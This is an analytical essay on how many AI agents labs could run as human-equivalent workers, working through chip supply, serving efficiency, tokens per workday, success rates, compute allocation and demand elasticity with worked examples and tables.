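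Li and Bye convert agents into full-time employees by comparing hours worked. A session that never stops runs for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. The frontier agents would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

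Counting hours ignores how much an agent gets done in each hour. Suppose a session writes 35 tokens per second without pausing, or 21 million tokens a week. It does the work of about 18 people by the thinking-speed conversion, and of between 0.5 and 5 by the METR conversion. Counting hours gives 4.2, near the top of the METR range, so it is a fairly generous estimate for software work. A session that often waits for tools writes fewer tokens and does the work of fewer people.

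The estimate also describes supply and doesn't predict use. Li and Bye note that companies may need longer to build the data centers, and that demand for so many agents may be too low. At current prices, selling just 20% of the computing power in their main estimate would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. To sell that much capacity, they would need even faster growth in demand, lower prices or both. Prices have fallen fast and seem likely to keep falling, but a lab could also use unsold capacity for its own agents.

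### What the estimates have in common

The table sets out what each estimate counts:

| Estimate | Chips it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing power | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Brains running nonstop | About 100,000 |
| Davidson | Chips that trained GPT-4 | Copies at 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Karnofsky | Chips that train the first human-level AI | Copies running for a year | Several hundred million |
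| Aschenbrenner | Inference chips once AI matches professionals | Human-equivalent workers | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei | Chips that train a model of about 2027 | Copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers on tasks AI can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | World's chips shipped 2025–2027 | Sessions running nonstop | 30 to 170 million |
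| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | World's chips shipped 2025–2027 | Sessions running nonstop | 1.9 billion |

Dean forecasts in AI 2027 that one company will run about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed, using only the 6% of its computing power allocated to research agents.

The estimates of 7 million AI workers in 2025 and hundreds of millions in 2027 can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first is for OpenAI alone and the second is for the whole world. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about 11% of the world total of 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026.

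Suppose a company has the same share of the chips in Li's estimate and uses 44% of them for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025. It could run 1.5 to 8 million frontier agents at once, which would work as many hours as about 6 to 36 million full-time employees. This range includes the 7 million that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI two years earlier, although the company would have far more chips than OpenAI had then.

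The lack of clear growth in the estimates comes from their methods, since chip capacity has grown quickly. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li found for the world's, and its model stayed the same, its 7 million workers would have become about 32 million by late 2026. Li and Bye's figures are probably lower because they consider agents on today's best models, which are likely to need more computing power than GPT-5 did and have to keep track of much longer texts than most chat users supply. If a lab keeps moving to more demanding models, its number of AI workers therefore need not grow as fast as its chip capacity.

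### Why a session is not yet a worker

All of these numbers assume that an AI worker can complete its task. Denain and colleagues' estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. It doesn't imply that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that the model would fail at however many tokens it used.

Epoch AI has tested how far this still holds by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. Models have to find the relevant background and use several tools, and evaluators judge the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. Mantell and Stewart report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 such tasks in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two,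 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

A month later, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard.

A model that scores 65% is not equivalent to 65% of an employee, because its errors take time to find and fix. If a report has sound charts but a wrong conclusion, someone has to find the mistake before anyone can use the report. How much the model helped depends on how long that takes. If people can check and repair an agent's work in a quarter of the time they would need to do it themselves, one person could supervise four human-equivalent workers, and 7 million such workers would need 1.75 million human supervisors. A lab might therefore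 run out of supervisors before chips.

The Epoch test is small, and its tasks come from a single research organization. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models meet this standard on substantially more projects than earlier ones did. The share of work that a session can finish alone is therefore rising, and the worker counts will become more meaningful as it does.

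In some ways, counting workers also understates what agents can do. They can work much faster than people, and agents running in parallel could share what each learns. Epoch AI adds that future models will probably do some tasks that no person could, which a count of human-equivalents cannot include.

### How many could be AI researchers

These estimates, apart from Dean's, cover work of every kind. Only some of the AI workers would do AI research, but the human workforce in that field is small. Denain and colleagues put the total staff of the frontier labs at roughly 10,000, many of whom aren't researchers. OpenAI could match that number with 0.14% of its estimated 7 million AI workers, or with 2.5% if it had only 400,000, the bottom of the 90% interval.

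Even on cautious assumptions, there were therefore enough chips by 2025 to run many AI researchers, but the models still couldn't do the whole job. Epoch AI built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether frontier models can automate AI research and development, and Stewart summed up the answer in October 2026 as "not yet". Agents can already write code, find bugs and run experiments, so a lab could use thousands of them for those parts of the work. People would still have to do the rest, however many agents the lab ran.

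## How much the estimates depend on serving cost

The published estimates use different methods, but the arithmetic behind nearly all of them fits one formula:

workers = chips × share used for agents × tokens per chip-day ÷ tokens per human-equivalent workday

Tokens here are output tokens, and a chip-day is 24 hours of one chip, including idle time. Serving efficiency affects only the third term.

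Suppose a lab has 100,000 GB200 chips and uses 20% of them for agents. In Epoch AI's middle case, with 25,000 input tokens per request, a rack of 72 chips writes about 125,000 tokens per second, which is 150 million per chip-day. If a workday takes 3 million tokens, within the range of 800,000 to 8 million that METR's software tasks imply, then:

100,000 × 0.2 × 150 million ÷ 3 million = 1 million workers

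If the lab's engineers double the tokens per chip-day and nothing else changes, the lab has 2 million workers. If it also switches to a model that needs 6 million tokens for the same work, the number falls back to 1 million. The same happens if the lab instead keeps its model and gives half of the agents' chips to customers.

A 1% change in any input changes the result by about 1%, but some inputs could plausibly vary more than others.

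### Which inputs vary most

The table changes one input at a time. Most of the figures come from earlier sections, but the utilization row is only an illustration.

| Input | Cases compared | Change in the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32- to 63-fold, if a copy of each does equal work |
| Context length | 128,000 or 8,000 input tokens per request | 40-fold, or about 14-fold with good caching |
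| Tokens per workday | 8 million or 800,000 | 10-fold |
| Share of chips used for agents | 6% or 44% | 7-fold |
| Success rate | 25% or 100% | 4-fold |
| Serving software | Before or after the largest scheduling gain in AgentX | 2.4-fold |
| Utilization | Chips busy 50% or 90% of the time | 1.8-fold |
| Speed per copy | 230 or 45 tokens per second | 1.15-fold |

The ranking is rough, because a lab chooses some of these inputs and has to guess at others. But even a very large software gain changes the count by less than the uncertainty about tokens per workday. An outsider who knew a lab's exact serving efficiency could still misjudge the size of its AI workforce several-fold. Serving gains matter more for year-to-year changes at a single lab, if it keeps using the same model for the same kind of work.

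The number of copies depends heavily on context length. If each copy runs at 35 tokens per second, the world's Blackwell chips, as totaled by Epoch AI, could run about 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 input tokens, 170 million with 25,000 or 14 million with 128,000.

The last figure is too low for agents that reuse their caches. If the whole input were already cached, a GB200 rack running at Epoch AI's calibrated speeds could generate at most roughly 28,000 tokens per second, because it must read the cache for each new token. That is nearly three times the average of 10,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. The gap between short and long contexts would then be about 14-fold, and speculative decoding could narrow it further.

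The context penalty also depends on the model, so no single penalty will fit them all. OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and 1.5 times the normal output price for requests above 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rates at any length. Prices don't necessarily reflect costs, but Epoch AI also timed both companies' models. The wait for the first token rose faster than the length of the input on GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, while the Claude models behaved very differently.

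Model choice has the widest range in the table and is the hardest to interpret. By Li and Bye's counts, the DeepSeek agents would finish more work in total than the Fable agents even if each did only about 3% as much. But running more copies doesn't help with tasks that DeepSeek can't do.

Speed changes the number of copies much more than the number of workers, because each faster copy does more per hour. The table uses Dean's slow and middle settings, and his fastest setting would reduce the number of workers far more.

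Chip utilization depends on demand, which rises and falls during the day. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. A lab could run more research agents in the quiet hours without changing its serving software, but only until its chips are busy all day.

### Whether tokens per task are rising

A lab loses part of each gain in serving efficiency if its agents use more tokens. Models now reason for longer than they did in 2024, and agents reread more text as their sessions grow. In the formula, longer reasoning raises the number of output tokens in a workday, while rereading lowers the number of output tokens a chip can produce. An estimate that also counts rereading as extra output tokens subtracts its effect twice.

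Token counts that combine input and output can be misleading because the share of output varies widely. In *More! More! More! Tech Workers Max Out Their A.I. Use*, a New York Times article from March 2026, Ege Erdil of the startup Mechanize estimates that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. That total would include about 27 million output tokens at the ratio in Epoch AI's middle case, 25 input tokens for each output token, but only about 2 million at the median input and output lengths in AgentX.

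Much of the rise in total token counts comes from rereading. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were cached text being reread. A cached token takes far less arithmetic than a new one, so agents didn't necessarily use five times as much computation as people.

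Longer tasks also take more tokens, but by Redwood Research's distinction, this reduces the number of AI workers the lab can run only if token use rises faster than the human work it replaces.

Token use for a given task has often fallen, as in Denain's FrontierMath example. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average. SemiAnalysis says that Claude Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference.

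Similarly ranked models can also differ in cost. In mid-2026, the average token cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to figures cited by DoiT, a cloud services vendor. *Cost per successful task*, from another vendor, LangWatch, reports a far wider spread of 800-fold on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 longer knowledge-work tasks.

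But when labs get a better model, they give it harder problems and higher token limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* confirms that higher limits let agents solve harder tasks. So tokens per task are partly the lab's choice, and making tokens cheaper gives the lab a reason to use more.

Spending inside the companies has grown. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used more than $600 of inference a day, at API prices, by mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending doubles roughly every month.

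An agent's time can be roughly priced from these figures. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% spend at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day. OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with an agent-workday defined as eight hours of running time. If both figures cover the same people, an agent-workday costs at least $300.

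Some Apple engineers may also reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, and estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day. These amounts are close to the range of 0.8 to 8 million for a human-equivalent workday, but that proves little, because nobody knows how much human work the tokens replaced. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, similarly notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

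We therefore can't say from public data whether tokens per workday are rising or falling overall. They seem to fall when a lab keeps giving its agents the same work and to rise when it pushes its newest model to its limit. AI research is more likely to be the second kind.

### When attempts fail

The formula so far treats every attempt as a success. If attempts succeed with probability *p* and detecting a wrong answer takes no extra resources, each finished task takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At a 50% success rate, that average is two, so the 1 million workers in the example would finish as many tasks as 500,000 workers who never failed.

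An agent that costs less per run can cost more per success if it fails often. LangWatch compares an agent that costs $0.80 per run and succeeds 78% of the time with one that costs $0.20 per run and succeeds 15% of the time. On average, a success costs $1.03 with the first agent and $1.33 with the second.

This arithmetic assumes that a model that fails a task has the same chance of success on the next attempt, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

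The table shows what this means for a lab that retries each task until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of attempts, assuming that attempts at the variable tasks succeed half the time.

| Maximum attempts per task | Tasks solved, if attempts were independent | Tasks solved, with METR's split | Attempts per solved task, with METR's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 2.6 |
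| 3 | 88% | 63% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 98% | 66% | 4.5 |

If attempts were independent, the last column would be 2.0 in every row. With METR's split, a growing share of retries goes to tasks the model can't do, so a lab with plenty of other work should usually give up on a task early or pass it to a stronger model.

Code that passes its tests may still be unusable. METR's *Notes* summarize a study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. If half of an agent's attempts pass and half of those are usable, the success rate is 25%, and each usable change takes four attempts on average.

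Checking by people adds a cost that cheaper inference doesn't reduce:

cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ *p*

Suppose an attempt costs $5 to serve and an engineer paid $150 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it. The check costs $37.50, so at a 50% success rate each successful task costs an average of $85. Halving the serving cost lowers that to $80, a saving of 6%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% instead would save 17%, so when people do the checking, improving reliability saves more than cutting the serving cost.

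Longer tasks tend to need human help along the way as well as a check at the end. The Rundown AI reports that at OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. If a count of workers ignores this help, some of the supervisors' work is wrongly attributed to the agents.

### Dollars per unit of research progress

METR (2026) proposes measuring all the costs of AI research together, including the chips that run experiments. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

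METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. It estimated from interviews with two regular contributors that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave AI agents a version that already trained the model in about 86 seconds and spent more than $10,000 on runs to improve it.

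The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' contributions.

In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. That left at most 10% to 30% for running the model, so halving the price of tokens would have cut the total by only 5% to 15%. METR says its setup probably led to wasteful experiments, since the agents always had four servers of H100 chips available. A more careful setup would cost less overall, and inference would make up a larger share of the total.

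METR also notes that cheaper runs would hardly change the horizons, because the agents' progress leveled off early. The agents ran out of good ideas while they still had money to spend, and more copies of the same model would probably not have helped. These models are no longer the newest, and The Decoder expects later ones to do better.

### A 30% serving gain, worked through

Return to the lab with 1 million workers. Its engineers improve the serving software by 30%, so each chip writes 195 million tokens a day instead of 150 million. Over the same period, the lab lets its agents reason for longer, and the tokens needed for a workday rise by 20%, from 3 million to 3.6 million. The number of workers becomes:

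100,000 × 0.2 × 195 million ÷ 3.6 million ≈ 1.08 million

The 30% gain in serving efficiency has added about 8% to the workforce (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). Small changes in the other terms can erase even that:

| What happens alongside the 30% gain | Workers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.30 million |
| Tokens per workday rise 20% | 1.08 million |
| Tokens per workday rise 30% | 1.00 million |
| Tokens per workday rise 20%, and customers get a tenth of the agents' chips | 0.98 million |

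The extra tokens can be worthwhile if they make the agents succeed more often. At a 50% success rate, the original 1 million workers finished the same amount of work as 500,000 perfectly reliable ones. If longer reasoning raises the success rate to 60%, the 1.08 million workers match about 650,000 perfectly reliable ones, which is 30% more than before. The lab then gets the full value of its serving gain, though most of it comes from fewer failures instead of a larger workforce. If the success rate stays below 60%, the lab would have finished more work without lengthening the reasoning, unless the longer reasoning solves problems the agents couldn't solve before.

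## Who gets the compute that efficiency frees

When serving models becomes more efficient, research agents compete with an AI company's other work for the freed chips. Paying customers want more tokens. Training teams want chips for new models and for synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. Researchers want to run more experiments, training and testing models to see whether an idea works. Some compute also goes to monitoring, where one model checks what another is doing.

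### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the total computing power available to five large US developers. For the end of 2025, its median estimates were 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

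Only OpenAI's total comes with a rough breakdown by use. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent $1.8 billion on inference, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), roughly three quarters of the combined amount. For 2025, press reports put its compute spending at $16 billion, including a projected $9 billion or so (56%) for R&D. Customers' share therefore rose from about a quarter to nearly half in a year.

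Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the training runs that produced its finished models, a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, and Epoch AI sees a similar pattern at other labs. These figures don't show how much went to research agents.

The larger the share of its chips a company uses to serve customers, the more chips it can free by serving them more efficiently. If OpenAI was using half of its chips to serve customers at the end of 2025, doubling its serving efficiency would have freed a quarter of its fleet without reducing the number of tokens customers received. That is about 435,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 386,000 OpenAI had in total a year earlier.

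### The AI 2027 projection

In his compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean projects how a leading AI company would divide its chips as it automates its research:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
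| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Customers' share shrinks, but the number of chips serving them still grows more than twentyfold, because the company's total rises from 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Dean also expects the company to delay releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research.

He holds research agents at 6% because more of them would leave the company with plenty of research labor but too few chips to test its ideas. In theory, the best split between agents and experiments depends on how well agents can replace experiments.

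Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess. He assumes that experiments took 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and training runs took 40%, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that final training runs took about 7%. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean's training runs can include ones that never led to a released model. Even so, experiments probably had a larger share in 2024 than he assumed, so the rise to 35% would be smaller. His monitoring figures also don't follow his own rule, under which a model that costs a tenth as much to run checks half of all tokens. That rule gives about 1% in late 2027, not 4%.

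Dean's shares show how much the size of the AI workforce depends on who gets the savings. Suppose serving efficiency doubles in late 2027. Customers, synthetic data and monitoring together use 39% of the chips, mostly to run models, so they could produce the same number of tokens with 19.5%. If the company gives all the freed chips to research agents, the agents' share rises from 6% to 25.5%. Each chip also does twice as much, so the agents can do 8.5 times as much work. If every use keeps its current share of the chips, the agents can do twice as much work. If the company moves half of the agents' chips to experiments, the agents can do no more than before.

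### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Customers may not leave any chips free. When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Its strength depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as *ε*: roughly, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If *ε* is the same at every price, then:

tokens bought ∝ price^(−*ε*)

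total spending ∝ price^(1−*ε*)

Suppose a lab doubles its serving efficiency and halves its price:

| Elasticity | Tokens customers buy | Their total spending | Chips needed to serve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 71% of before | 71% of before |
| 1 | 2 times as many | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 141% of before | 141% of before |

The last two columns match because the price and the chip time per token have both halved. When elasticity exceeds 1, a fall in price raises total spending, and customers want more chips than before. That leaves fewer for research agents unless the lab buys more chips or turns customers away.

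The lab can also keep its price the same. If nothing else changes, customers then buy the same number of tokens, and half of the chips that served them become available for other work. So the lab's pricing partly determines how many agents it can run.

Many customers pay a flat subscription fee instead of paying by the token. *The Next Web*'s "OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost" points out that companies designed these subscriptions for a person typing into a chat window. Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran up a monthly bill of $1.3 million with 100 agents. That is about $13,000 per agent, far more than any subscription covers. Subscribers pay nothing extra for more tokens until they reach their plan's limit, so they benefit from more efficient serving mainly through higher limits.

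Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the AI market as a classic Jevons paradox, in which the cost of compute is falling sharply but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. But spending on AI could also be rising because the models have improved, in which case it would have risen even if prices had stayed the same.

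Growth in total token use reveals little about the elasticity, because the estimate can be above or below 1 depending on which price is used. In a rough calculation, if token use grows tenfold in a year and a lower price is the only reason, the elasticity is ln(10) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price). This gives 32 with the 7% yearly fall that Zhu found in models' own list prices, 4.5 with the 40% fall in Zhu's overall index, and 0.9 with Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold fall in the price of a fixed level of performance. A figure of 32 is absurd, which suggests that much of the growth has causes other than list prices. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of the elasticity for tokens.

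### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand rises 2.9-fold a year relative to capacity. Even if the world's chips could serve ten times current demand, they would fall short in a little over two years.

The growth figure comes from the number of tokens Google processes and from a count across all providers by Exponential View, a research and newsletter business. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's Blackwell chips could supply that at medium context lengths, but only 500 million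 a second at 128,000 input tokens per request. A shortage would therefore affect agents with long contexts well before it affected ordinary chat.

The comparison has a basic weakness because it counts only tokens that companies have already served, and these can't have outgrown the capacity to serve them. If served tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have filled idle chips, taken chips from other uses, or spent less computation on the average token, which smaller models and cached input could both explain. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the models were or how context lengths changed, and that many providers changed their prices over the period. Demand for a given model at a given price may therefore be growing much more slowly than tenfold.

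With Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, the gap between demand and supply also widens more slowly, by 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

The prices companies pay for chips are more convincing evidence of scarcity, because companies would be unlikely to pay a premium if chips were plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one data center and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term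 compute.

### What an internal agent costs when chips are scarce

When customers would buy every token a lab can produce, running an internal agent costs the lab the revenue it could have earned by selling the tokens the agent uses. The value of a gain in serving efficiency therefore depends on whether the lab has such demand.

Suppose a lab's chip produces 1 million tokens an hour, which customers buy for $10. A research agent that needs 500,000 tokens uses the chip for half an hour and costs the lab $5 in lost sales. If serving efficiency doubles, the agent needs only a quarter of an hour, but the chip could have produced 500,000 tokens for customers in that time. The lab still loses $5 if the price hasn't changed. The agent becomes cheaper only when the price of tokens falls or when customers stop buying everything the chips can produce.

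Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models as gross margin, so $600 of tokens at API prices (what outside developers pay) would cost OpenAI about $300 to serve. But if a lab has already paid for the chips and they would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost is close to zero. Research agents are therefore cheapest to run at quiet hours and just after a new data center opens.

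A lab may still choose agents over customers if it expects research to earn more later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, interprets the company's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also notes that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to give up some sales. But it has large bills ahead, and customers will have to pay for much of them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports on the spending plans in the same filing, and Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments even higher, at roughly $800 billion.

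### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of a lab's own use of agents. It uses "researcher" to mean anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

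According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, the median researcher's spending on agents rose from $14 a day in late March to more than $600 a day by mid-August. At that rate, spending doubled roughly every 26 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about a month.

Before June 2026, the research organization's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. That is about one agent per researcher running around the clock. At that rate, an organization of 2,000 people would average about 2,000 copies running at once, compared with the 300,000 that Dean projected for early 2027.

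Use varies widely around the average, both between people and over the day. OpenAI says a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and Tunguz gives four as the typical number. These figures count each day's peak and include subagents, so a researcher whose one agent hands work to three others reaches four without supervising four projects. OpenAI also reports that by June, users at the 99th percentile across the whole company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

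The agents' work has also become more varied. In January, they spent most of their tokens writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of research work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still took up very little. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

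OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may make agents look more reliable than they are. Agents needed more human help on more complex tasks.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute grew over the same period, and The Rundown AI notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

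Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that agents help its engineers. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours of work on 8% of contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

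### How much of OpenAI's compute the agents take

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of its chips that research agents use, but its spending figures allow a rough guess. Suppose the research organization has 2,000 people, each using agents worth an average of $940 a day at API prices, the minimum worked out in the previous section. That would total about $690 million a year. With a 50% margin, serving the agents would cost OpenAI about $340 million, or 0.7% of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

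The headcount is an assumption, and the true average could be several times higher, because $7,000 a day is only the minimum for the top tenth of researchers. The share could therefore be 1% to 4%, and the upper end would match Dean's guess for 2026.

Spending can't keep doubling every month for long. Starting from 0.7%, it would approach Dean's 6% after three months and exceed OpenAI's whole 2026 compute budget after eight. Before then, either growth has to slow or OpenAI has to give the agents chips now used for customers, training and experiments. OpenAI may have been able to let its researchers use as much as they liked until mid-August because their total use was still small.

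### Where the chips went after a pause

A security incident in July 2026 unexpectedly tested how OpenAI moves chips between uses. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to a more secure system. During this time, most runs with models in the new Astra class were meant to test safety and security improvements.

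The clearest reassignment of chips came after the pause, in the week following August 7, when OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell another 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, so the total hardly changed. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in this group of workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth that week.

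OpenAI concludes that when new rules close off one use of compute, it stays valuable and researchers will find another use for it. The same is probably true of chips freed by more efficient serving, because the same projects are waiting for compute. But OpenAI analyzed only reinforcement learning workloads, so its figures can't show whether customers would get any of the freed chips. The figures also cover only one week after a sudden restriction, when researchers had little time to plan.

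### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published comparable figures on how much its researchers spend on agents. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic seems to use Claude heavily in its own work, but these measures of code can't be converted into chips or agent-hours.

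Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's researchers used 0.7% of its compute, the share estimated for OpenAI above, their agents would cost about $70 million a quarter to serve.

It is uncertain how much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI guesses that slightly less than half of Google's compute goes to DeepMind's research and models, including Gemini use in Cloud. Compute freed by more efficient serving therefore has more competing uses at Google than at OpenAI, including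 some that have nothing to do with language models.

### Lower cost or more useful agents

Cheaper inference can explain only a small part of the 43-fold rise in OpenAI's spending. If OpenAI's serving cost halved between March and August and the elasticity was 2, a generous assumption, its researchers would have used four times as many tokens. Spending at API prices grew by about ten times that factor, and token use must have grown about as much as spending unless those prices went up sharply.

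Agents also succeeded more often over these months and could take on longer tasks, so researchers had more reason to start one even at an unchanged price. Demand also grew among outside customers, who pay for what they use. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, driven largely by demand for coding and other agents. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, describes 2026 as the year this way of working took off nearly everywhere, not just at OpenAI.

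Researchers don't pay for their own tokens, but their employer limits how many they can use. OpenAI hasn't said how its limits changed. More efficient serving may have let it raise them by making more tokens available, but OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, which would have had the same effect.

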